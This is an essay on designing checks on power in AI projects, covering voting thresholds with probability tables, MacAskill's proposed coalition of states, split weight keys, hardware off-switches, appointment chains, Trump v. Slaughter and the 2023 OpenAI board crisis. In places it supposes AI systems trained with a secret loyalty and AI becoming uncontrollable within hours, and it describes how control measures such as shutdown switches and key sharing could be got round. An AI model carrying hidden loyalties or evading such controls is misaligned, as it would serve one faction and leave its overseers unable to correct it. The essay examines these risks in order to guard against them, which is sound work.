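Most decisions in an AI project can safely stay with one manager. A company that voted on every purchase would get little done, and few purchases could hurt anyone. But a person who alone controlled one of a few key decisions could use it to take power or to hide that they had. One such decision concerns the model specification, the document that states how the project's AI systems should behave and whose instructions they follow.

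| Decision | What one person could do with it | How easily others could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or pausing training | Build a more capable system in secret, or train a hidden loyalty into it | Easily, until someone uses or copies the model |
| Changing the model specification | Make every system obey him | Easily at first, but hardly at all once those systems do the work of the people who would object |
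| Using a model inside the project | Replace staff with systems that never refuse | Less easily every month, as staff leave |
| Deploying a model outside | Put a compromised system into armies and ministries | Slowly, once users depend on it |
| Granting access | Keep the best capabilities for himself and his allies | Easily, though he keeps whatever he gained in the meantime |
| Releasing the weights | Give the model to an ally, or to everyone | Not at all |
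| Spending | Cut off money to the people who check on him | Slowly |

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the board of a state project use simple majorities for low-risk, reversible decisions, such as approving a new test, and supermajorities for decisions that might be irreversible. She puts internal use of a new model in the second group, though many people would think of public deployment as the big step. A chief executive who needs permission to sell a model but not to use it internally could hand his whole company over to AI before anyone voted.

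A charter should ensure that no small group can make any of these decisions alone, even by the easiest route. If a deployment needs approval from five of seven directors, but four can avoid that requirement by reclassifying the deployment as a test, then four directors are enough. When counting how many people a decision requires, someone who sits on two of the bodies counts once.

### Giving people a reason to resist

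Each body also needs some way to defend its share of the decisions. James Madison addressed this in *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay supporting the proposed US Constitution. He thought that written limits alone would not keep the branches of a government apart, and that the people in each branch needed "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. He wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," because an official whose own standing depends on the powers of his office will defend those powers, even if he is only moderately public-spirited.

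Many safety committees would fail this test. A committee that can vote against a training run but cannot see the evaluation results lacks the means to resist. Part-time directors lack the motive if they lose nothing when the chief executive ignores them. Madison also wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in the others' appointments and pay. He wrote that if the legislature could cut judges' salaries, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".

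Madison thought the branches could not be equally strong, because the legislature naturally dominates in a republic. He therefore wanted to split it into two houses, elected differently and connected as little as possible. The strongest part of an AI project is probably the technical leadership, which trains and runs the models. By Madison's reasoning, the person who controls the training code should not also control the data centres and the weights.

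An AI project can't assume, as Madison could, that different officeholders will have different ambitions. If the board, the auditors and the chief executive all rely on the same AI system for analysis and drafting, a secret loyalty in that system could influence all three. Some of the overseers' advice should therefore come from people or from another developer's AI.

### What agreement costs

Madison's essay doesn't specify how many people should have to agree. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock address this question in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a group of N people, under which K of them must agree before the group acts. He makes this choice before he knows which future votes he will win.

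Two costs depend on K. The external cost, C(K), is the harm he expects from decisions others make against his wishes. It falls as K rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because he can then veto anything that would hurt him. The decision cost, D(K), is the time and bargaining that agreement takes, and it rises with K. The best rule sets K to minimise C(K) + D(K).

D(K) rises most steeply near unanimity. A group that needs only a few of its members can replace anyone who asks too much for his vote, but when it needs everyone, nobody can be replaced and the most stubborn members get the best terms. If decision costs were all that mattered, dictatorship would be the best rule. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge this in another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, and think it is the element of truth in the idea that dictatorships are efficient.

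Decisions have different cost curves, so they should have different voting rules. If a decision could take away someone's property, its external cost stays high until the number of people who must agree (K) is close to the size of the group (N), and the owner may prefer no collective action to a weaker rule. Releasing model weights is a similar case, since nobody can take them back. Requiring near-unanimity for an ordinary equipment budget, however, would waste the directors' time.

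The theory has a serious gap when applied to AI projects. In Buchanan and Tullock's account, the person choosing the voting rule is a member of the group, so requiring unanimity protects him completely. But almost no one an AI project could harm has a vote in it, so a board could unanimously approve something terrible for the rest of the world. A higher voting threshold protects outsiders only if some members would object on their behalf.

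Buchanan and Tullock also consider a rule that lets any one member commit the whole group. Their example is a town where any resident can order road repairs and all the taxpayers share the bill. Residents would order too many repairs, because each gets the full benefit of a better street and pays little of the cost. Even so, the rule may be a good one for pausing an AI project.

### Seven members and two kinds of mistake

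Suppose that a board has seven members who make up their minds independently, and that each would back an abuse of power with probability 0.1. A lone leader with the same character would go ahead 10 per cent of the time. If the abuse needs four votes, its chance is the probability that four, five, six or all seven members back it:

35(0.1)⁴(0.9)³ + 21(0.1)⁵(0.9)² + 7(0.1)⁶(0.9) + (0.1)⁷ ≈ 0.0027, or 0.27 per cent.

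Now suppose that the project has become dangerous and needs to pause, and that each member has a 70 per cent chance of recognising this. A pause happens only about 65 per cent of the time if it needs five votes, but about 99.6 per cent of the time if it needs two.

| Votes needed out of seven | Chance of passing if each member agrees with probability 0.1 | Chance of passing if each member agrees with probability 0.7 |
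|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 99.98% |
| 2 | 15% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 65% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 33% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 8% |

Steps that add to the project's power should therefore need many votes, and steps that halt it should need few. Using majority rule for every decision is a poor compromise, since about one necessary pause in eight would fail to pass.

The drawback is false alarms. If each member wrongly sees a danger with probability 0.1 when there is none, the middle column also gives the chance of a needless pause. Under the two-vote rule this is 15 per cent at each review, so a board that met ten times would have about an 80 per cent chance of at least one needless pause. Requiring three votes cuts the chance to 2.6 per cent per review and still catches 97 per cent of real dangers.

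Whether two votes or three is better depends on the stakes. Requiring two votes instead of three catches an extra 2.5 per cent of real dangers but raises the false alarm rate by 12.4 percentage points. If one review in a hundred involves a real danger, two votes is better only if missing a danger is more than about 490 times as bad as pausing unnecessarily. That is clearly true of a catastrophe that kills a great many people, but not of an embarrassing product fault.

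These probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on the members' independence. If one person chose all seven, or they all trust the same misleading report, they may nearly always decide the same way, and the chance of an abuse rises back towards 10 per cent.

The low threshold should also apply only to pauses that bind the leader. Otherwise, a president could use the power to pause AI to take control, by cutting off the courts, the opposition and the press while keeping his own access.

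### When one member has two thirds of the votes

MacAskill's proposed coalition of states, published by Forethought, shows how a voting rule can look safe but fail. A major decision would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, so it could block any major decision, but the two conditions are meant to stop it from making one alone.

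Companies' shares carry no votes, so the American share of the votes rises as companies buy in. The United States holds 52 per cent of the equity, so if companies own c per cent, its share of the votes is 52 ÷ (100 − c). This reaches two thirds when companies own 22 per cent, just under the 23 per cent on sale to later members.

The problem might exist from the first day, before anyone has bought those shares. Unless someone can vote them in the meantime, the United States starts with 67.5 per cent of the votes, the same as if companies owned them all, and falls below two thirds only after other countries have bought more than 1 per cent of the equity. Another 10 per cent of the equity goes to countries in good standing whether they invest or not, but the board of governors has seats only for countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If nobody votes that 10 per cent either, the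 United States starts with 52 ÷ 67, or 78 per cent, of the votes, and other countries would have to buy more than 11 per cent of the equity to bring it below two thirds.

In each of these cases, only the founders' consent requirement stops the United States from making major decisions alone. MacAskill's draft treaty omits that requirement. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need only two thirds of the votes. A United States with that share could choose the company that builds the AI, drop the ban on loyalty to a single country, release the weights and rewrite the treaty. Requiring the founders' consent would raise the smallest group able to make these decisions from one government to six.

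The draft also leaves some important decisions off its list, such as starting a training run and spending money. Deployment is on the list, but the draft doesn't define the word, so it is unclear whether using a model inside the project would count. The United States alone could decide anything not on the list, though the project would still have to follow a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes.

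MacAskill describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, so the omission may be a slip. But a government that wanted control would have reason to leave it in the final text. The obvious fix is to write the founders' consent into the treaty. Another is to require two thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, so that the United States would always need another 14.7 per cent from other countries. But if companies owned 23 per cent, the other countries would have 25 per cent between them, and any group of them with a little over 10 per cent could block every major decision. A company with several classes of shares, such as Anthropic, needs the same kind of check.

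### Splitting keys and sharing switches

A country that loses a vote can still seize the data centre by force. MacAskill's split weights and shutdown switches are meant to protect the other founders if the United States seizes the project's computers once AGI exists. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The draft treaty omits both safeguards, although it puts half the computing power on American territory.

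For the weights, MacAskill suggests a technique called Shamir's Secret Sharing in a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. The idea behind it is simple. Two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point. If the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and several people each know one point on the line, any two of them can work out the key and none of them can do it alone. To require six people, the designer replaces the line with a curve of degree five:

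f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The designer picks the a's at random and gives each founder one point on the curve. Any six points determine the key, but five are consistent with every possible key as long as the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.

This protects weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Whoever controls the computer at that moment might copy the weights and could then keep using the model without further consent.

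*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way around this. Each participant runs only part of the model. The parts keep changing so that the model works normally at every step, but parts from different steps don't work together, so someone who collected all the parts over time would not have a usable model. The method was designed for commercial networks, where participants want to charge for access. It assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker has more than a small fraction of the computing power. A project with half its computers in one country breaks the second assumption. An attacker might also learn enough by taking part to build an equally good model.

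MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse the shutdown switches. Under his alternative, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy its own. The American chips would keep running even if the other founders destroyed theirs, so this is a weaker check and would be easier for the United States to accept.

If any of nine governments can shut everything down, false alarms are likely. Suppose each independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing so needlessly in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent. A shutdown switch that works from abroad also needs an outside network connection, which is a security risk. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks, and accepts that even the president would then have to order a halt through someone on site.

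Chips that need regular permission to keep working would avoid part of this conflict. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design with thousands of small security circuits spread across each chip, and suggests that using the chip could require approval from several independent parties. Each approval covers a limited amount of computing, so the chip would stop by itself if the parties withheld the next one, and they would not need to reach a switch in an emergency. The chip still has to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which might worry the operator of an isolated data centre. The circuits would take up little space. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives a figure of 40,000 transistors per circuit, so 10,000 circuits would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

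The participants could also share control over the rules that the chips enforce. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version for treaties, in which the device accepts new rules only if all or a large fraction of the participants have signed them. A state that makes its own chips could still leave by switching to ordinary ones, but this would take time and the others could respond.

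Ansari found no working prototype of a chip that measures its own computing for regulators, and cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. People writing a charter today can split keys and divide the staff who run the data centres, but they can't rely on these chips, which may not be in wide use until the 2030s.

### Two officers and one president

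Nuclear weapons show both the uses and the limits of physically dividing control. Under the US military's two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. In an underground launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both. These precautions protect against a thief or a rogue officer.

The US president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. He may consult advisers, and officers check that the order comes from him, but he needs nobody's consent. One person can therefore decide on the most destructive act available to any government. The usual justification is speed, since a missile from another continent arrives in about half an hour. An AI project will rarely have so little time to decide whether to train or deploy a model, and its charter can set separate rules for the cases in which it does.

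An AI project could easily copy the two-person rule and overlook its limits. If two engineers have to unlock the weights together but both report to the same chief executive, the executive can order both to do it. The people who hold the keys should have no superior in common. In the nuclear case, officers can still refuse an order they believe is unlawful, but an AI project that automated the keyholders' jobs would also lose the protection of human refusal.

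### What rival armies do to coups

Many rulers have tried to protect themselves by dividing armed force. They set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's command, so that no single force can take over the state. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist, described it in an interview with Hamilton College as one of the most common ways of trying to prevent a military coup. It is also one of the few forms of divided power that researchers have tested against a long record of attempts to seize control.

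De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data on many countries' security forces with sixteen case studies. She found that coup attempts against rulers with rival security forces were less likely to succeed but no less frequent. The odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin says her 2020 book uses a larger dataset that covers 110 countries over fifty years. She thinks a new force provokes plots by causing resentment in the army, but also makes them harder to carry out. The economist Jerg Gutmann writes in a review of the book that his own research on the question also left him unimpressed with counterbalancing, the use of rival forces, as a way to prevent coups.

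Rival forces could protect a ruler by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, but De Bruin's case studies suggest that coup attempts fail more because some soldiers are willing to fight back. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she argues that members of a presidential guard or militia resist because a new regime might demote or disband them. This is close to Madison's point about personal motives, since they defend the ruler to protect their own organisation.

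New forces may not cause the additional attempts, since rulers who already expect a coup are more likely to create such forces. De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't rule out this explanation. The type of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services preceded more attempts, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Rival forces also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. De Bruin compares a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that escalated into war.

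De Bruin's evidence is about armies that turn on rulers, mostly in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. She says the book does not cover rulers who seize more power for themselves, which an AI project also has to worry about, so her findings apply only by analogy. They suggest that a second body with real power can make a seizure of power fail, but may not deter every attempt. They also suggest setting up such a body at the founding, before anyone has power that it would take away. The protection came from people who had something to lose and were able to fight. A rival force of AI systems would have no such interest unless somebody had trained it to resist, and whoever controlled the training could remove that resistance.

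### The risk of deadlock

Dividing decisions among separate bodies might leave the project unable to make any. Suppose a plan needs four votes out of seven on each of two independent boards. An abuse that each member would back with probability 0.1 passes about once in 134,000 attempts. But a good plan that each member would back with probability 0.7 passes 76 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent with one board and 67 per cent with three. The first board already removes most of the danger of abuse, so each extra board adds little safety and still blocks good plans.

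Veto holders can also demand something in return for their consent. A founding country whose share of the key is essential could demand money or chips before it agreed to decrypt a model. Requiring six of nine shares makes this harder than requiring all nine, because the other holders can still decrypt the model if up to three refuse.

Madison worried that a president with an absolute veto over laws might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. The Constitution therefore lets two thirds of each house of Congress override the veto. An AI project could give its safety board a similar veto, which would stand unless, say, six of seven trustees overturned it and published their reasons.

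Hastings-Woodhouse considers a different danger, that an employee might sabotage the project by halting training under the pretence of a safety concern. To prevent this, the project could let staff only request a halt, and a compliance team would have to review each request quickly. She leans towards letting anyone halt training immediately, because she can't rule out AI becoming uncontrollable within hours or even minutes. To limit the damage from sabotage, she would require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. Toyota gives every worker on its production lines a similar power, a cord that stops the line, and still produces cars in large numbers.

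However, an AI project might not restart as quickly as Toyota's production lines do. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority for some decisions, such as resuming training after a pause. If five of seven directors had to agree, and each had a 0.7 probability of correctly voting to resume, about a third of needless pauses would continue after the first vote. It might work better to let a halt by a member of staff lapse after a day unless at least three of the seven directors vote to extend it. On the same assumptions as before, the board would extend 97 per cent of justified halts and 2.6 per cent of needless ones. A supermajority could then be required only to end pauses that the board had voted to extend.

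Deadlock does less harm if the charter states what happens when nobody agrees. Most of the decisions in the first table have a reasonable default. Without agreement, new training doesn't start, the weights stay locked and the existing model specification remains in force. For spending, last year's budget should continue, because otherwise a leader could close the audit office by blocking the new budget. Removing a chief executive and withdrawing a dangerous system should both count as decisions to stop, with thresholds low enough that a few of the chief executive's allies can't block them.

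Some decisions have no safe default. If thieves are already using a stolen copy of the model to attack hospitals, and the only good defence is a newer model that the board has not finished testing, then waiting and deploying are both dangerous. A charter that requires five votes for every deployment will sometimes block one that is needed, while a charter that lets the chief executive decide alone in emergencies gives him a reason to declare them.

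## Appointing and removing the people in charge

Requiring four votes out of seven gives no protection if the chief executive can appoint four directors who always vote as he wishes. In the earlier example of seven independent directors, each with a 0.1 probability of backing an abuse of power, an abuse had only a 0.27 per cent chance of getting four votes. With four loyal directors, that chance returns to 10 per cent, the probability that the chief executive himself backs the abuse.

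| Directors who follow the leader | Chance that an abuse gets four votes out of seven |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.86% |
| 3 | 3.4% |
| 4 or more | 10% |

Even without a majority, a leader with three followers on the board needs the support of only one of the four independent directors, which makes an abuse more than twelve times as likely as on a fully independent board.

A loyal majority also protects the leader from dismissal, if dismissal takes a majority vote. It has less effect on rules that let a few directors stop something. Suppose the leader's four followers never vote for a pause he doesn't want, and the other three directors each recognise a real danger 70 per cent of the time. A two-vote rule then produces a necessary pause 78 per cent of the time, but a three-vote rule does so only 34 per cent of the time. Designers who expect the leader to influence appointments therefore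 have a reason to accept the extra false alarms of the two-vote rule.

### Following the chain to its origin

An appointment chain is the sequence of who appoints and removes whom. A reviewer can trace one by starting with a person who holds an important decision right, such as the chair of the safety board, and listing who appoints her, who can reappoint or remove her, and who fills her seat if she leaves. The reviewer then does the same for each of those people. The chain ends when it reaches someone outside the project, such as voters or a court. If it returns to a name already on the list, it is a circle, and the people in it may answer only to one another.

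The power to remove often matters more than the power to appoint. An appointee who is grateful to the chief executive can change her mind later, but she has a reason to keep pleasing him for as long as he can dismiss her.

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a decision on the US president's power to dismiss officials, quotes Madison, who in 1789 wanted officers of every grade to depend on the president, and the president "on the community". This chain of dependence ends with the voters, but every officer below the president depends on one person.

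Circular arrangements, in which people help choose those who can remove them, are easy to miss because each step looks normal. A chief executive suggests candidates to the board's nominating committee, the board elects them, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. After a few years, most of the directors are people the chief executive suggested. The charter may give the chief executive no role in appointments, so it helps to check who draws up the shortlist in practice.

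Appointment is also circular when trustees choose their own successors. This keeps investors and the chief executive out of the selection, but it still matters who chose the first trustees. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic's executives had picked the first members of the trust that elects part of the company's board.

### Ways to fill a seat

| Method | What it helps to prevent | What it costs |
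|---|---|---|
| Several nominating bodies | One person filling most of the seats | Members may speak for their sponsors, and sponsors can make deals |
| Self-selecting trustees | Capture by investors or a government | Nobody outside can correct their mistakes |
| Staggered terms | A sudden takeover of the board | A bad board also takes years to replace |
| Single terms | Members pleasing whoever could reappoint them | Experience leaves with each member |
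| Confirmation by a second body | Appointment of cronies | Seats stay empty when the two bodies disagree |
| Eligibility rules | Conflicts of interest, or one party holding every seat | Fewer candidates, and someone has to judge who qualifies |
| Lottery | Packing the board or bribing members in advance | Unsuitable people may win a seat |

These methods work best in combination because each has a weakness. For example, if three bodies nominate three, two and two members of a seven-seat board, none of them can fill a majority of seats alone, but any two can by agreeing on candidates. If seven bodies nominate one director each, four must agree to fill a majority.

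Staggered terms delay a new appointing authority from gaining a majority on a board. If a board has seven members with single seven-year terms, one of which ends each year, the authority must wait three to four years for the four vacancies it needs. With fourteen-year terms and a vacancy every two years, the wait is six to eight years, longer than one presidential term. These waits hold only if no director leaves early. A leader who can make directors' work unpleasant or offer them better jobs can shorten the wait.

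Confirmation votes need a rule for empty seats. If the chief executive can fill a vacancy temporarily while the confirming body deliberates, he has little reason to seek its agreement. Eligibility rules are also weaker than they look. A law can limit one party to three of five seats, but a president may be able to fill the other two with members of the other party who agree with him.

How well a lottery works depends on who is in the pool. If a fifth of the candidates in a large pool are friends of the leader, a random draw of seven gives him a majority about 3 per cent of the time. If half are his friends, the chance is 50 per cent.

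### How Venice chose its doge

Venice chose its doge, the head of state, by a mix of lotteries and elections from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. The doge served for life, and the leading families feared that one of them would make the office hereditary.

Officials drew thirty members of Venice's Great Council by lot, then drew again to reduce them to nine. The nine elected forty people, and a lottery kept twelve of those. The twelve elected twenty-five, and a lottery kept nine. These nine elected forty-five, and a lottery kept eleven. The eleven elected forty-one, who elected the doge. The winner needed at least twenty-five of their votes. Candidates also needed large majorities in the smaller groups, such as seven votes in a group of nine.

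The lotteries made it hard to know whom to bribe, and the high thresholds made factions bargain. A faction with 60 per cent of the council would have won seven or more of the first nine places only about 23 per cent of the time. Otherwise, its opponents could have blocked its candidates, so the two sides would have had to find people both could accept.

In *Electing the Doge of Venice* (2007), Miranda Mowbray and Dieter Gollmann found that the Venetian method gave minorities some opportunities while still favouring popular candidates, and offered some resistance to corruption. They also described a simpler procedure with very similar properties, so an AI project would not need ten rounds. A couple of random draws from a pool that several bodies had approved, with an election between them, might provide most of the benefit.

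Even with careful selection, Venice still needed a way to remove a doge. Marino Faliero became doge in 1354 by this method and plotted the next year to seize absolute power. The Council of Ten, which was responsible for state security, discovered the plot and had him beheaded. The method also served a narrow class. After 1297 a few noble families increasingly monopolised the Great Council, and ordinary Venetians had no vote in any round. An AI project that draws all its candidates from one small professional circle would have the same fault.

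### What central banks show

Central banks provide some of the best evidence on protected appointments, because many countries have tried them and inflation is easy to measure. Governments often want low interest rates before an election, and an independent governor can refuse to lower them. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti tested the idea in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992) by scoring the laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on sixteen features, including who appoints the governor, who can dismiss the governor and how long the term lasts. They also counted how often each country actually changed its governor.

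Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had no clear link to inflation, but frequent changes of central bank governor went with higher inflation. Argentina changed its governor about 0.93 times a year, so the average one lasted about thirteen months. Low turnover doesn't prove independence, though, because a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades.

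The link between governors' turnover and inflation is weaker than it first appears. In *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (2008), Dreher, Sturm and de Haan studied 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation makes a governor more likely to leave office soon afterwards. Once they allowed for this, turnover no longer predicted inflation. In *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010), Klomp and de Haan pooled 59 studies and found that journals had favoured positive results, but that independence still had a genuine effect.

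The protection a law gives may depend on the rest of the political system. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu et al., 2008) found that making central banks independent reduced inflation most in countries with moderate constraints on their rulers. Rulers under weak constraints could ignore the reform, and countries with strong constraints already had fairly good policy.

AI projects differ from central banks in many ways, and abuse of AI is harder to measure than inflation. Still, the evidence suggests that protection from dismissal works when something outside the organisation makes its leader respect that protection. Someone judging an existing project should therefore check how many safety directors have left early and why, as well as how long their terms are supposed to last.

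### When the president can dismiss the overseers

If the US government runs the project, the constitution now limits how far Congress can protect the people in charge from dismissal. The law has moved back and forth for a century. In *Myers* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that President Wilson could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, although a statute required it. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court ruled against President Roosevelt, who had dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a legal cause. It reasoned that the commission's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive's. On that basis, Congress allowed the president to dismiss members of many regulatory bodies only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

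The Court narrowed this exception in several later cases and ended it on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Court held, six to three, that the FTC exercises executive power, that this power belongs to the president, and that he must be able to dismiss those who use it on his behalf. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

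The majority's main argument is that voters can hold one president accountable more easily than several people who share executive power and cannot be dismissed, because they know whom to blame. This is a serious objection to independent overseers of any kind. But it assumes that voters can still punish the president at the next election, and a president who used obedient AI systems to stay in power would remove that check too.

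On the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in her post (DLA Piper, 2026). Trump had claimed a cause for dismissing her, but Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, explains that the ruling was narrow and rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, reads the ruling more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI board would have no such tradition. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in Slaughter's case, asked why only bodies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

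These rulings weaken the civilian safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a state AI project. The board's power to block training looks like an executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its members at will. Members of a board that only gave advice might stay protected from dismissal, but the president could ignore their advice. It is unclear how far lower-ranking officials, such as an inspector general inside the project, would be protected. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not say whether the president may directly dismiss officials appointed by a department head.

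Congress can still make dismissal less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission can act. If the law forbade any large training run without four votes on a board of five, a president who dismissed two sceptics would be left with three members, too few to approve a run. He would need the Senate to confirm at least one replacement. This works only if runs are forbidden unless the board approves them, and if the law bars the president from installing temporary members. A hostile Senate could also paralyse the project by refusing to confirm anyone, and the rule would offer little protection if the Senate were on the president's side.

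Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that a president would probably veto a law that took power away from agencies he now controls, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass one. It would be much easier to write such limits into the statute that creates the AI project. Private companies and treaty bodies can still appoint overseers whom their leader cannot dismiss, because the ruling concerns officials who exercise the president's power. This is an argument for those forms of ownership.

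### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board made the best-documented attempt to remove the head of a leading AI project when it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had all the formal power it needed. OpenAI's announcement of the dismissal (2023) described the non-profit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, under a structure that Altman had helped to design, as TIME notes. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outside directors (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley), and any four could dismiss the chief executive.

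Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's dismissal for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). That happened when several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. The board had always had the power to dismiss Altman, but it could use that power in practice only after these departures.

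The outside directors already had their own complaints. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it, Fortune (2024) reported. She learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, she said that no single act had caused Altman's dismissal and described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported.

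At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the board's discussions "disappear".

Sutskever and the three outside directors signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They also removed Brockman from the board. The next day they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

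The directors quickly lost control of the explanation for their decision. McCauley testified that they heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati could have told the staff that her own concerns had contributed to the decision. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in doing so and was waiting to see which side would prevail, without realizing that her own position would influence the outcome.

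The board also had trouble finding a leader. Over the weekend it discussed a merger with Anthropic, and Toner testified that making Anthropic's Dario Amodei chief executive was an option worth considering, according to Lopatto (2026). Sutskever recalled that the other directors supported a merger much more than he did. Toner has publicly disputed this and denied arranging the call with Anthropic, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The talks ended quickly. On Sunday night, two days after announcing Murati's appointment, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video company Twitch. By then Murati was helping Altman to return, and the two exchanged 78 text messages in fourteen hours.

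Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire Altman and everyone who wanted to follow him. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella described the hiring offer as a contingency plan. The American Bazaar reports that he also testified that he had feared the staff would leave en masse, which would have been bad for Microsoft too.

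On 21 November Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. GeekWire published the candidates' names after the court released the thread. Nadella objected to two of them because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. By evening Altman had proposed a board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, without a board seat at first. The board he had proposed took office, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had dismissed him to remain.

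The appointment process was circular because a dismissed chief executive proposed the people who would have the power to dismiss him again. He also consulted an investor that had no formal right to choose any of them. Nadella testified, correctly, that the board could have ignored his suggestions, but the old directors were negotiating while their staff prepared to leave.

Taylor and Summers, whom Altman had proposed as directors, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the inquiry found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the two directors' independence, and they may have been fair, but the inquiry would have been more convincing if Altman had not proposed the people overseeing it.

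At trial, the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

### Why the board lost

The design was partly to blame, because it made the board's power to fire Altman very hard to use. The directors could not stop him from taking the staff to Microsoft, which could employ all of them. They also relied on him for the information they needed to supervise him. McCauley had thought the structure would resist pressure from investors, but said it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

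The directors could still have refused to reinstate Altman and let most of the company's employees leave. Sutskever recalled that when executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission, Toner answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed and signed the letter for Altman's return. If a board will not accept the loss of the company, anyone able to threaten the company can force the board to give way.

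The directors also made avoidable mistakes. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had not checked Murati's claims with the other people involved, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. Nadella called the board's handling of it "amateur city". Both men had reasons to play down the case against Altman, since Nadella's company had invested billions and Sutskever estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. But Sutskever's admissions damage his reputation, which makes them more credible.

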